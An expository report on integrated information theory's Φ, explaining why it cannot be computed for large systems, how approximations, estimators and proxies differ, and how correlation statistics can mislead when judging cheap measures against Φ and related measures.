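# When cheap measures track the intractable quantities they stand for: integrated information and the internals of neural networks

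## Why exact integrated information cannot be computed for large systems

Researchers who study the inside of a brain or an artificial neural network often want a number they cannot compute, so they compute a substitute. This report calls the number they want the target and the substitute a cheap measure. It is hard to tell whether a cheap measure is a good substitute, because checking it directly requires computing the target.

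Integrated information, written Φ (phi), is roughly how much a system as a whole specifies about its own past and future beyond what its parts specify separately. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced integrated information theory in 2004, with Φ as its proposed measure of consciousness. Φ is a useful case because researchers can compute it exactly in very small systems and compare substitute measures with it there. How well the substitutes track Φ does not depend on whether the theory is true.

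People want such numbers because systems with the same outputs can work differently inside. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks that respond identically to every input at a chosen delay. One is recurrent, meaning that its connections form loops, and has 0.28 bits of integrated information. The other passes signals down a chain and has none. They also examined 30 recurrent networks trained on one task, all with perfect accuracy. The smallest set of internal units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

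A language model consists of layers. Text enters as lists of numbers, one list for each word or word fragment, and each layer computes new lists, called activations, from the previous ones. Components within each layer, called attention heads, move information between positions in the text. Each head assigns weights to earlier positions and uses them to copy information forward. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is small, has 144 attention heads.

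### Entropy and mutual information

Most cheap measures, and the older versions of Φ itself, rest on a few definitions from information theory. Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x):

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has 0. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once one knows Y:

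H(X|Y) = Σ p(y) H(X|Y = y)

If X is the coin and Y is a sharp photograph of it, H(X|Y) is 0. If Y is some other coin, H(X|Y) is still 1 bit. Mutual information is the difference between the two, the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The photograph gives 1 bit about the coin and the other coin gives 0. A photograph so blurred that people misread it 11% of the time gives about half a bit. The measure is symmetric, so the coin gives as much information about the photograph as the photograph gives about the coin.

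Time-delayed mutual information applies the same formula to one system at two moments, τ steps apart:

I(X₍t−τ₎; X₍t₎) = H(X₍t₎) − H(X₍t₎ | X₍t−τ₎)

A lamp that starts on or off at random and then switches every second has an entropy of 1 bit. Its time-delayed mutual information is also 1 bit, because its past state determines its present one. If a fair coin toss sets the lamp every second instead, its entropy is still 1 bit, but its time-delayed mutual information is 0 bits.

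Suppose two lamps each copy the other's last state every second. Over one second, neither lamp's past gives any information about its own present, but the past of the pair determines the present of the pair, which gives 2 bits of information. This 2-bit surplus of the whole over the parts taken one at a time is the intuition behind Φ. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) quotes Tononi's description of it as information in the whole "over and above the information generated by the parts". The surplus depends on the time step. Over two seconds, each lamp gets its own old state back, so the parts account for all the information and the surplus is zero.

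### The calculation, step by step

The full calculation is much more elaborate than the one for the lamps. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) sets out version 3.0 of the theory with a running example of three logic gates. *PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the example with the software package of the same name, the standard tool for computing Φ.

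Gate A is an OR gate reading B and C. Gate B is an AND gate reading A and C. Gate C is an XOR gate reading A and B, so it comes on when exactly one of them is on. The calculation starts from the transition probability matrix, a table giving the probability of moving from any state to any other. These gates are deterministic, so each state has one successor:

| State of A, B, C now | State one step later |
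|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 100 | 001 |
| 010 | 101 |
| 110 | 100 |
| 001 | 100 |
| 101 | 111 |
| 011 | 101 |
| 111 | 110 |

Suppose the system's current state is 100, with A on and the others off. Φ is defined for a system in a particular state, so a different state could give a different value.

The next step is to examine each mechanism, which is any subset of the elements in its current state. There are seven here: A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. Each constrains the system's past and future to some degree. Since A is an OR gate and is on, B and C cannot both have been off in the previous state. That rules out two of the eight possible past states and leaves the other six with probability 1/6 each. This distribution is A's cause repertoire, and the corresponding distribution over next states is its effect repertoire. The set of elements that a repertoire describes is its purview. The purview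 of A's cause repertoire can be all three elements, just B and C, or any other subset.

The next step is to test for integration. For each pairing of a mechanism with a purview, one splits the pair into two parts, replaces the connections between the parts with random noise, and recalculates the repertoire. For example, when the mechanism ABC is intact, its effect on all three elements is to give the next state 001 a probability of 1. If gate B's next state is cut off from everything else, B acts as an AND gate with random inputs, which turns on one time in four. The cut version therefore gives 001 a probability of 3/4 and 011 a probability of 1/4.

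Version 3.0 compares the two distributions by the earth mover's distance, which is the probability that has to be moved multiplied by the number of elements that differ between the old state and the new. Here, 1/4 moves between states that differ in one element, so the distance is 1/4. No other split gives a smaller distance, so this one is the minimum information partition, and the mechanism's small-φ value over this purview, on the effect side, is 1/4. Version 3.0 takes the minimum because a mechanism is not a single whole if even one split leaves the distribution unchanged.

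Each mechanism keeps one past purview and one future purview, in each case the one with the highest φ. For the mechanism BC, the best past purview is AB, with φ = 1/3. A mechanism's φ is the smaller of its past and future values. Mechanisms with φ above zero count as "concepts", and in this example six of the seven qualify. AC does not, because splitting it loses nothing.

Those calculations describe the system's parts. To get capital Φ, which describes the whole, one makes a one-way cut through the system, replacing the connections from one group of elements to the rest with noise, and recalculates every concept from scratch. The cuts run in one direction because an element that only receives input from the rest, or only sends output to it, does not belong to the whole. Oizumi and colleagues compare such an element to an employee who transcribes a company's board meetings but cannot give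 the board feedback. For the three gates, the cut that changes the set of concepts least severs the connections from A and B to C. It eliminates four of the six concepts, and the distance between the original set and the set that remains after the cut gives Φ = 1.92.

The last step is to repeat the whole procedure for every candidate subsystem, treating the elements outside it as fixed background. The subsystem with the highest Φ is the "complex", and any subsystem that overlaps it is excluded. Here the complex is ABC as a whole.

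### Versions of the theory

Researchers have changed the definition of Φ several times, and the letter has not always stood for the same quantity. Version 1.0 dealt only with stationary systems. Version 2.0, from 2008, measured a system in a particular state. Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, restate its formula, which compares what the present state of the whole reveals about the past with what the parts reveal separately:

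D( p(past of whole | present of whole) ‖ Π p(past of part | present of part) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), a standard measure of how far a distribution p is from a distribution q. For the two copying lamps, the whole gives the true past state probability 1 and the parts together give it 1/4, so D is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Version 2.0 picks the minimum information partition after a normalisation that favours parts of similar size. Without the normalisation, the weakest cut would usually separate one element from all the rest, and Φ would be trivially small.

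Version 3.0 covers a system's future states as well as its past ones, introduces concepts and the search over purviews, and replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the earth mover's distance. Its Φ values cannot be compared with those from earlier versions. For example, Oizumi and colleagues give Φ = 1 for a two-element "photodiode" in which each element constrains only the other, much like the lamps that scored 2 bits under version 2.0.

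Version 4.0, which Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out, separates two jobs that capital Φ used to do together. A quantity called system φ now determines which set of elements counts as the complex. On the effect side, for a given cut, it is

φ = p(s′|s) × log₂( p(s′|s) / p_cut(s′|s) )

where s is the current state, s′ is the next state that the system most strongly specifies, and p_cut is the probability after the cut. (Negative values count as zero.) The cause side has a matching formula, and the smaller value counts. To find the minimum partition one divides by the largest value the cut could give, which equals the number of connections it could sever, and then one reports the undivided number. Capital Φ has become a sum over the complex's internal structure: the φ values of its "distinctions", which are the successors to concepts,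 plus those of the relations among them. So two papers can both report integrated information for the same network and mean different things.

### Where the cost comes from

Each step above is a search over subsets or over ways of splitting them, and the number of these roughly doubles, or worse, with every added element. For systems of binary elements the counts follow directly from the definitions in version 3.0:

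| | 3 elements | 6 elements | 10 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Mechanisms | 7 | 63 | 1,023 |
| Mechanism–purview pairs, past and future | 98 | 7,938 | 2,093,058 |
| Ways to split the largest such pair | 31 | 2,047 | 524,287 |
| One-way cuts of the whole system | 6 | 62 | 1,022 |
| Candidate subsystems of two or more | 4 | 57 | 1,013 |
| n × 53ⁿ | 4.5 × 10⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |

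The searches are nested, which adds more to the running time than the size of any single search. The calculation repeats the search over mechanisms and purviews for each cut, and the search over cuts for each candidate subsystem. The distance calculation at the innermost level is itself exponential in the size of the purview, although Mayner and colleagues found an exact shortcut for the effect side. They put the total running time on the order of n × 53ⁿ for n binary elements, which describes how the work grows in the worst case, not the exact number of operations. At that rate, each new element multiplies the work by more than 53, so a computer a million times faster could handle only three more elements.

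Measured times are somewhat shorter than the worst case. Mayner and colleagues ran PyPhi on rings of noisy majority gates, using 32 processor cores. Three gates took about 1 second, five took 16 seconds and seven took 2.75 hours. If adding two more gates multiplied the time by the same factor again, nine would take about ten weeks. Sparse networks run faster because missing connections let the software skip many cases. Mayner and colleagues put the practical limit at roughly 10 to 12 elements. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (Nilsen, Juel and Marshall, 2019) gives the same limit but notes that some researchers have investigated systems of 20 to 30 elements, which requires special assumptions about the system.

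The limit has hardly moved since. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, puts it at about a dozen units for exact computation and explains why mathematicians have not found an easy way around it. The definition minimizes over partitions and maximizes over causes and effects, and again over subsystems. The value for a system cannot be built from the values for its parts, and a small change in wiring can change it abruptly. In a paper that depends on exact values, He and colleagues used only networks of four and five units.

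Exact Φ can be found for some large systems with special structure. Mayner and colleagues prove that Φ is zero for any set of elements in which some element has no direct or indirect route to another. A purely feed-forward network of any size therefore has a Φ of exactly zero, and no search is needed.

Mayeux's own result is a lower bound on the Φ of version 4.0 for rings in which each unit takes the exclusive-or of itself and its next two neighbours. It shows that Φ exceeds 26 million at 20 units and 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ at 40. Mayeux worked with AI assistants, and the proof assistant Lean checked the proof. The bound holds for one family of networks in one state. For rings of 11 units or fewer, the formula gives a negative number, so the bound becomes informative only at about the size where exact computation stops being feasible. Mayeux also warns against extrapolating from small systems, because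 designs whose Φ grows at very different rates can look nearly the same at computable sizes.

### The need to know every transition

Even with unlimited computing power, calculating Φ would require the complete transition probability matrix, including the rows for states that the system never visits in ordinary operation. Φ treats all past states as equally likely, so the rows for rare states count as much as those for common ones. To fill in the matrix, an experimenter has to put the system into each state and observe what it does next, repeatedly if the system is noisy. If the elements update independently given the current state, as the theory assumes, the matrix for n elements has n × 2ⁿ entries, which is 10,240 for ten elements and about 32 billion for thirty.

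This table cannot be built for a brain, as Oizumi and colleagues acknowledge, because neuroscientists can mostly only record the states a brain happens to pass through and cannot set it to each possible one. Mayner and colleagues caution that tables derived from observed time series, such as recordings of the brain's electrical activity, may violate the analysis's assumption that a system's next state depends only on its present one. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, report that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system, and argue that it may not even have a defined value for such systems.

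Even a little missing information can ruin the result. When He and colleagues left one unit of a four-unit network unrecorded, networks with system φ ranging from 0 to 1.13 bits produced identical one-step recordings. They prove that in this case any valid 95% confidence interval must have an expected width of at least 1.02 bits, while the largest possible value for a four-unit system is 1.21 bits. More data of the same kind does not help, because the recordings contain no information about what is missing.

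An engineer can read every weight in an artificial neural network and set any activation, which gives them a large advantage over a neuroscientist. But activations are continuous and the calculation needs discrete states, so someone has to choose how to divide the values, and Φ depends on that choice. The calculation is also still too large. Even if each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads were reduced to an on/off switch, which would discard nearly everything the heads do, the system would have about 2 × 10⁴³ states, and n × 53ⁿ would be roughly 10²⁵⁰.

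## Approximation, estimator and proxy, and what it means to track a quantity

Nobody can compute Φ for a brain, or for a network the size of GPT-2 small, so researchers who want to test integrated information theory on real data compute something else. Some call the result an approximation to Φ. Barrett and colleagues object to the word because they think it makes the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is. They say A approximates B only if both quantities are well-defined and one can bound the difference between them. They argue that everything researchers have so far computed from brain recordings is only a proxy for Φ.

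Their example of an approximation comes from physics. Einstein's general relativity gives the most accurate path for a rocket, Newton's theory gives a slightly different one, and physicists can calculate the largest possible gap between the two. Their example of a proxy is gross domestic product (GDP) as a measure of a country's standard of living. People can learn something about how a country is doing from its GDP, but no formula connects GDP to the well-being of the country's residents, so nobody can say how far off it might be.

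Barrett and colleagues also discuss transfer entropy, which is how much one variable's past helps to predict another variable's next value, beyond what the second variable's own past already predicts. The value calculated from recordings converges on the true value as the recordings get longer, provided that the system's statistics stay the same over time. A rule with this property is an estimator. They count it as an approximation, but convergence is a weaker guarantee than a bound, because the error eventually vanishes but convergence does not limit how large it is after, for example, ten minutes of recording.

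They also count Granger causality as an approximation to transfer entropy, which is more doubtful because Granger causality keeps only the linear part of the relationship. If one variable's next value is the square of another's present value, and the second variable is positive as often as negative, Granger causality can be zero while transfer entropy is large. So Granger causality meets their definition only where someone has shown that the nonlinear part is small.

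The same number can be an estimator of one quantity and a proxy for another. Suppose a neuroscientist calculates the transfer entropy between two channels of an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity from the scalp. The result is an estimate of the transfer entropy between those two signals, but only a proxy for how much information one brain region sends to another, because no known formula links an EEG signal to the information in the neurons underneath. Whether a measure is an approximation therefore depends on which quantity it is meant to track.

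### Costly targets and undefined targets

Barrett and colleagues also make the stronger claim that Φ has no defined value for a brain. If they are right, no method can approximate it.

Barrett and Mediano (2019) give the full argument in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*. They argue that the formula for Φ yields no number even for someone with unlimited computing power. They separate this problem from the difficulty of calculating Φ, since a brain could have a definite Φ that no outside observer could ever calculate, just as a beach has a definite number of grains of sand.

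The main reason is memory. The table of transition probabilities exists only if the system is Markovian, meaning that its present state is enough to fix the probabilities of the next one. Imagine a lamp that always takes the state it had two seconds earlier. Whether it will be on in one second depends on whether it was on one second ago, and the table doesn't include earlier states. One could average over the possible histories, but different assumptions about them give different tables. Barrett and Mediano point out that brain activity has memory at many levels, from the currents through a cell membrane up to the EEG.

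Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, describes a standard way around this by including the past in the state. If the lamp's state is the pair "now and one second ago", there are four states, each with exactly one successor, so the next state depends only on the current one. This works for any system whose memory has a finite length. Tegmark adds that any system obeying classical physics is Markovian if one describes it in full detail and uses a short enough time step.

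But the fix can change what one is measuring. The new table for the single lamp is the same as the table for two lamps that copy each other, which count as an integrated system with a Φ of 1 in version 3.0 of the theory. Under the theory, researchers must also consider every way of dividing a system into units, states and time steps (every "graining") and use the one with the highest Φ. Barrett and Mediano argue that a single graining with memory leaves that maximum undefined, and that excluding such grainings would be a new rule that needs its own justification.

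Their other answer is that adding more history does not always lead to a stable result. They consider a random walk, in which a number goes up or down by 1 at each step, and an observer who records only whether the number is above some threshold. If it is above the threshold now, the probability that it will be above it at the next step is 0.5 if it is certainly at the first position above the threshold, and 0.95 if it is equally likely to be at any of the first ten. The longer the walk has been going on, the more positions are possible, and no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many positions.

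Continuous quantities cause the same trouble. Φ treats all states as equally likely beforehand, but a neuron's voltage has no exact upper and lower limits between which to spread the probability. Dividing the voltage into steps may not help, because it is uncertain whether Φ stays finite as the steps get finer, according to Barrett and colleagues. The 2019 paper also had an objection to the earth mover's distance in version 3.0, which depends on how far apart individual states are. For states that are not just on or off, there are several equally good ways to define this. For example, the states (0, 0) and (3, 4) are 7, 5 or 4 apart under three standard definitions. Version 4.0 no longer uses the earth mover's distance, and in 2026 Barrett and colleagues repeat only the objections about memory and continuous values.

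Small discrete systems mostly avoid these problems. However, Krohn and Ostwald (2016) point out in *Computing Integrated Information* that two purviews of a mechanism can tie for the highest φ. Version 3.0 does not specify which to keep, and the choice can affect Φ.

Φ is easier to define for artificial neural networks than for brains, so the problem is closer to being only the amount of computation it takes. In a recurrent network, the next activations depend only on the present activations and inputs, so there is no hidden memory if every unit is recorded. The numbers in a computer also have a largest and a smallest value, so a uniform distribution over them exists, although Φ would then depend on the number format.

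The difference between a target that is hard to compute and one that is undefined matters in practice, because mathematicians can prove things about the first without computing it. Mayeux, for example, proved a lower bound for rings of 40 units. More generally, Nilsen and colleagues note that the Φ of any subsystem is a lower bound on the Φ of the complex, because the complex is the subsystem with the most Φ. No one can prove such bounds for an undefined target, and a faster computer would not help. The only remedy is to change the definition.

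### Shortcuts with partial guarantees

Several ways of speeding up the calculation do not fit neatly into either category. PyPhi includes two that Mayner and colleagues call approximations, but the two have very different guarantees.

The "cut one" shortcut narrows the search for the cut that changes the system least by trying only cuts that separate a single element from the rest, in one direction or the other. In a system of ten elements, it tries 20 of the 1,022 one-way cuts. The smallest change among these 20 cannot be lower than the smallest among all 1,022, so the result is an upper bound on Φ. With three elements, all six possible cuts separate a single element, so the result is exact. For a ring of seven gates, the shortcut reduced the running time from 2.75 hours to about 38 minutes.

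Φ is never negative, so its true value lies between zero and the "cut one" value. Strictly speaking, this bounds the error and makes "cut one" an approximation in Barrett and colleagues' sense, but the bound is as large as the "cut one" value itself. A result of 0.01 narrows Φ to a small range, while a result of 5 leaves anything from 0 to 5 possible.

The guarantee also depends on the version of the theory. In version 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues choose the cut with the smallest loss per connection but report its total loss. Suppose a cut through the middle of a network severs nine connections and loses 1.8, or 0.2 per connection, while the best single-element cut severs five and loses 1.5, or 0.3 per connection. A full search picks the middle cut and returns 1.8. A search limited to single-element cuts returns 1.5, which is too low, so a restricted search no longer guarantees an upper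 bound.

The "no new concepts" shortcut saves time in another way, by recalculating only the concepts that the intact system had. Cutting a system can make a reducible mechanism irreducible, which adds a concept. PyPhi normally checks for this by recalculating every concept after every cut, but the shortcut skips that check. Mayner and colleagues say that new concepts are rare in many types of systems and that the shortcut is therefore often accurate, but its result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on Φ. The shortcut is exact whenever no cut creates a new concept, though the obvious way to confirm this is to do the full calculation that the shortcut is meant to avoid.

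In the small networks that Nilsen and colleagues tested, both shortcuts agreed almost perfectly with exact Φ. If anything, the one without a bound was slightly closer.

Tegmark's fast partition search is a third case. It applies to simpler versions of Φ for systems with linear dynamics, where a matrix A gives the strength of each variable's influence on every other variable one step later. The search sets influences below a threshold to zero and raises the threshold until the largest connected piece of the network contains about half the variables. The cut separates that piece from the rest. Finding connected pieces is quick even in large networks, whereas checking every way to halve a network is impractical because the number of ways grows exponentially with the network's size.

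To test the method, Tegmark generated 7,000 random matrices for 16 variables and compared the results with an exact search over all 12,870 equal splits. Accuracy increased with the ratio of the information lost by the worst partition to that lost by the best. The method was exactly right 95% of the time when this ratio was above two, and 99.96% of the time when it was above three. When the ratio was below about two, the method tended to overestimate, with a median error of up to 15%.

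Picking the wrong partition does little harm when all partitions lose similar amounts. If the worst partition loses less than twice as much as the best, even choosing the worst less than doubles the answer. A user can also often tell whether the losses differ widely. The fast search returns the loss for an actual partition, so the result is never below the true minimum. If the user then finds another partition that loses more than three times as much as that result, the ratio between the worst and the best must be above three. Tegmark recommends running the search twice, once on A and once on the matrix of covariances between the variables, and keeping the smaller result. Both results are upper bounds on the true minimum, so the smaller one is at least as close to it as the other.

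These figures all concern finding the best partition for a simpler measure, not whether that measure tracks the Φ of version 3.0 or 4.0. As with transfer entropy and the EEG, a good approximation to one quantity may be only a proxy for the quantity people care about.

In *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2017) studied an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the minimum information partition if the measure is submodular. A measure is submodular if adding an element to a small group increases it at least as much as adding the same element to a larger group that contains the small one. For such a measure, the number of evaluations grows with the cube of the number of elements. For 100 EEG channels, that is on the order of a million evaluations, compared with about 6 × 10²⁹ ways of splitting the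 channels in two. A measure based on mutual information is submodular, but stochastic interaction and geometric integrated information are not. When Kitazono and colleagues tried the algorithm on these last two measures, it still found the right partition nearly every time.

They could check this against an exhaustive search only in small systems. For larger ones, they compared the algorithm with a search based on random sampling. Agreement between two search methods is weaker evidence, because both could miss the same partition.

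### Whether measured agreement is enough

One could object that Barrett and colleagues ask for too much. "No new concepts" has no bound and works very well in tests, while "cut one" has a bound that is often too loose to be useful. Kitazono and colleagues' algorithm did almost as well without its guarantee as with it. The example from physics can also support the objection. Astronomers rightly relied on Newton's theory for more than two centuries before anyone had Einstein's theory to compare it with, because it kept agreeing with their observations.

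Measured agreement can provide a statistical bound on how often a method makes large errors. If a method makes no large errors in 7,000 randomly chosen cases, one can be 95% confident that it makes them in fewer than about 1 in 2,300 cases drawn from the same population. For someone who plans to use the method on that population, this bound is as good as a theorem for most purposes.

The phrase "the same population" is a problem because people want a cheap measure for systems where they cannot compute the target, and those systems are never in the test set. They are larger than the test systems, and usually different in other ways. Newton's theory worked for the other planets but went wrong for Mercury, which is closest to the sun and so in the strongest gravity. For Φ, Mayeux warns against extrapolating from small systems. Nilsen and colleagues treat agreement in small networks only as a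 minimum requirement, and say they do not know whether their results extend to larger systems or to other dynamics. A proven bound does not have this problem. For example, "cut one" gives an upper bound under version 3.0 for a system of any size.

If the target is undefined for a system, nobody can measure how well a proxy agrees with it. An index computed from brain recordings may still be very good at distinguishing conscious patients from unconscious ones, but its target is then consciousness rather than Φ.

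A measure can be useful without a bound, but then there must be another reason to expect its agreement with the intractable quantity to carry over to new cases. Understanding why the measure works and when it should fail can provide that reason. Tegmark's search is an example, since it is clear why the method struggles when no partition stands out.

### Four senses of tracking

"Agreement" has been doing a lot of work so far, and it can mean several things. A cheap measure can track its target in at least four respects:

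| Respect | What the measure gets right | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The number itself, within a stated error | Is Φ about 1.9? |
| Rank | Which of two systems has more | Is Φ higher in network A than in network B? |
| Side of a threshold | Whether the target is above or below some level | Is Φ above zero? |
| Direction of change | Whether the target went up or down in one system | Did training raise Φ? |

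If a measure had no error at all, it would succeed in all four. Real measures often succeed in one and fail in another.

Small errors can put systems in the wrong order if their true values are close together. If every reading is within 0.05 of the truth, the order of two systems is certain only when their readings differ by more than 0.1. With errors of that size, the ranking of a set of networks whose Φ values all lie between 1.00 and 1.05 could be completely wrong.

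A measure can rank cases perfectly without showing the quantity's value or which side of a threshold it falls on. A thermometer with no numbers on it shows which of two rooms is warmer, but not whether either is below freezing. Someone would first have to find the freezing point on its scale, which requires some cases where the true temperature is known. One-sided bounds can also help with thresholds. The "cut one" value is an upper bound on Φ, so a value of 0.3 proves that Φ is below 0.5, but a value of 0.7 doesn't show whether it is.

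Of the ways a proxy can track a quantity, direction of change is the one people most often take for granted. Suppose everyone in a town has a bathroom scale that is off by a fixed amount, and the amount differs from scale to scale. Each person can track the direction of change in their own weight by comparing today's reading with last month's. But the readings don't reliably rank people by weight, because the heavier of two neighbours can get the lower reading.

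A measure can also rank networks correctly but get the direction of change within each one wrong. Suppose ten networks have target values of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and the measure gives exactly those values. Training then raises the target by 0.1 in every network but lowers the measure by 0.1. The measure still ranks the ten networks perfectly, and the rank correlation across all 20 measurements, from before and after training, is 0.985. Comparing different networks, however many, would not reveal that the measure moved in the wrong direction in every one.

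A measure that never puts two systems in the wrong order can still fall on average when the target rises. Suppose the target can be 0, 1 or 2, and the measure gives 0, 0.9 and 1 for these values. Ten systems start with a target of 1. After an intervention, six have a target of 2 and four have a target of 0. The average target has risen from 1 to 1.2, but the average measure has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6, because the measure hardly distinguishes 1 from 2. *Qualitative Evaluation of Associations by the Transitivity of the Association Signs* (2014) treats the general problem. If X is positively correlated with Y, and Y with Z, then X and Z need not be positively correlated, even when X is related to Z only through Y. In the example, X is the intervention, Y the target and Z the measure.

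### A rank correlation of 0.81 with no ability to rank

Most studies that compare an easily computed measure with its target report a single correlation. For measures of Φ, this is often Spearman's rank correlation, which is the correlation between the ranks of the two sets of values. It reflects both how well the measure ranks cases and how well it separates groups of them.

Suppose the target is zero in 600 of 1,000 systems and has a different positive value in each of the other 400. A cheap measure gives all of the 400 higher scores than any of the 600, but within each group its scores are random. It separates zero from non-zero perfectly but gives no information about which positive values are larger.

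On the target side, the 600 zeros are tied, so each gets the average of ranks 1 to 600, which is 300.5. The other 400 get ranks 601 to 1,000, which average 800.5. The measure has no ties, so its ranks run from 1 to 1,000, but the group averages are the same. The calculation then has three parts:

- The covariance of the ranks comes entirely from the gap of 500 between the two groups, because the order within the groups is random. It is 0.6 × 0.4 × 500² = 60,000.
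- The variance of the target's ranks is the same 60,000 plus the spread within the 400, which adds about 5,333, for a total of 65,333.
- The variance of the measure's ranks is (1,000² − 1)/12, or about 83,333.

The rank correlation is 60,000 / √(65,333 × 83,333) ≈ 0.81, which many readers would call strong, but it is zero among the 400 systems that are not tied.

The same arithmetic gives the results for some other measures:

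| The measure's scores | Rank correlation, all 1,000 | Rank correlation, the 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Separates the groups, orders the 400 at random | 0.81 | 0 |
| The same, but gives all 600 zeros one identical score | 0.92 | 0 |
| Separates the groups, orders the 400 perfectly, gives the 600 zeros different scores | 0.89 | 1 |
| Orders the 400 perfectly but scatters the 600 zeros among them at random | 0.18 | 1 |

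A measure that orders the 400 nonzero values at random can have a higher correlation (0.92) than one that orders them perfectly (0.89), only because the first gives all the zeros the same score. If 900 of the 1,000 values were zero, the first measure's correlation would be 0.996.

The third row also shows that the coefficient cannot always reach 1. If the target has ties and the measure does not, even the best possible ordering gives only 0.89 here. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) notes that ties at zero heavily affect the coefficient. *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (2025) concludes that judging the strength of an association in such data requires knowing the range the coefficient could have taken as well as its value. It also describes the rank correlation "away from zero", calculated only from cases where both variables are positive. Reporting this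 next to the overall figure would expose the problem, as the last column of the table does.

This matters for Φ because many small networks, including all those without loops, have a Φ of exactly zero. When Nilsen and colleagues left out the networks with a Φ of zero or one, their correlations dropped for every measure not derived directly from the definition of Φ.

### Measures that agree with the target but not with each other

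Two measures that are easy to compute can each have a correlation of 0.7 with the target and still be uncorrelated with each other.

To see why, rescale the target T and the measures X and Y so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If X has a correlation of a with T, one can write it as a part that follows T and a leftover part that is uncorrelated with T. The same goes for Y, with a correlation of b:

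X = aT + √(1 − a²) · E

Y = bT + √(1 − b²) · F

The leftovers E and F also have a variance of 1. The correlation between X and Y is then

ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) · corr(E, F)

The correlation between the leftovers can be anything from −1 to 1. With a = b = 0.7, the first term is 0.49 and the square root is 0.51, so the correlation between the two measures can be anything from 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02 to 0.49 + 0.51 = 1.

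Geometrically, a correlation is the cosine of an angle, and 0.7 corresponds to about 45.6 degrees. Two measures that each correlate at 0.7 with the same quantity can therefore be about 91 degrees apart, slightly more than a right angle. *Angles, triangle inequalities, correlation matrices and metric-preserving and subadditive functions* (2014) covers the underlying theorem, that the three angles must satisfy the triangle inequalities. If the measures' correlations with the quantity are a and b, both positive, they are certain to correlate positively with each other only if a² + b² is greater than 1. When a and b are equal, each must be above 1/√2, or about 0.71. Even at 0.9 each, the correlation between the measures could be as low as 0.62. The same limits hold for rank correlations, since these are ordinary correlations between ranks.

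Suppose the target is the sum of two independent ingredients that vary equally, and each measure captures one of them. Each measure then correlates with the target at 0.71, but the two measures have a correlation of zero with each other. Measures inspired by Φ can easily be like this, because the theory requires a system to be both unified and able to enter many different states, and a measure may capture only one of the two. If both measures instead responded to the target itself and had unrelated errors, they would correlate at 0.49. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *when is correlation transitive* makes the related point that knowing what causes the correlations lets one improve on the general limits.

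Two measures can have a correlation of 0.95, or even 1, with each other and zero with the target if both respond to the same irrelevant property, such as a network's overall activity. Agreement among easily computed measures is therefore evidence that any of them tracks the target only if there is a separate reason to think their errors are unrelated.

Agreement between two measures is more useful once someone has compared one of them with the target. If measure X has a correlation of 0.7 with the target and 0.95 with measure Y, then the correlation between Y and the target must lie between 0.44 and 0.89. This range is wide even though X and Y look almost interchangeable, and it applies only to the kind of systems on which the correlations were measured.

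## Six candidate measures that disagree with one another

Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six measures that researchers can calculate from a system's ordinary activity. Five are versions of integrated information, and the sixth, causal density, is an older, related measure. They applied all six to the same simulated networks and found that no two agreed consistently. They calculated the measures from the networks' known statistics, not from recordings, so estimation error cannot explain the disagreements.

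None of the six measures is the Φ of version 3.0 or 4.0 of integrated information theory. Five are versions of integrated information derived from version 2.0, which treats every past state as equally likely. These five instead weight past states by how often the system actually visits them. This makes them usable on brain recordings and continuous quantities, but it also means they are based on what usually came before the present state rather than what could have caused it.

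### One definition becomes two

Write X for the state of the whole system at one moment and X′ for its state one step later, with M and M′ for the same two states of a part. Averaged over states, the formula of version 2.0 has two equivalent forms for any given way of splitting the system:

I(X;X′) − Σ I(M;M′)

Σ H(M|M′) − H(X|X′)

The first form is the information lost by treating the parts separately, and the second is the extra uncertainty about the past. Since mutual information is entropy minus conditional entropy, the second form exceeds the first by Σ H(M) − H(X), which measures how strongly the parts correlate at a single moment. If every past state is equally likely, the parts are independent and this difference is zero.

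The parts of a real system are usually correlated, so the two forms give different numbers. Barrett and Seth therefore had two measures when they replaced the uniform distribution with the system's own statistics in 2011. The first form is now called whole-minus-sum Φ, and the second is called integrated stochastic interaction.

Tegmark gives two extreme cases, restated here with lamps. Suppose two lamps start in the same randomly chosen state and never change. The pair's past gives 1 bit of information about its present, and each lamp's past gives 1 bit about its own present, so whole-minus-sum Φ is 1 − 2 = −1 bit. Stochastic interaction is 0. Now suppose a new coin toss each second sets both lamps to the same state. The past gives no information about the present, so whole-minus-sum Φ is 0. But the uncertainty about the past is 2 bits for the lamps treated separately and 1 bit for the pair,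 so stochastic interaction is 1 bit.

*Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (Oizumi, Amari and colleagues, 2015) rejects both measures because of cases like these. It requires that integrated information never fall below zero or exceed I(X;X′), the total information between the system's past and present. Whole-minus-sum Φ can be negative, and stochastic interaction can exceed I(X;X′).

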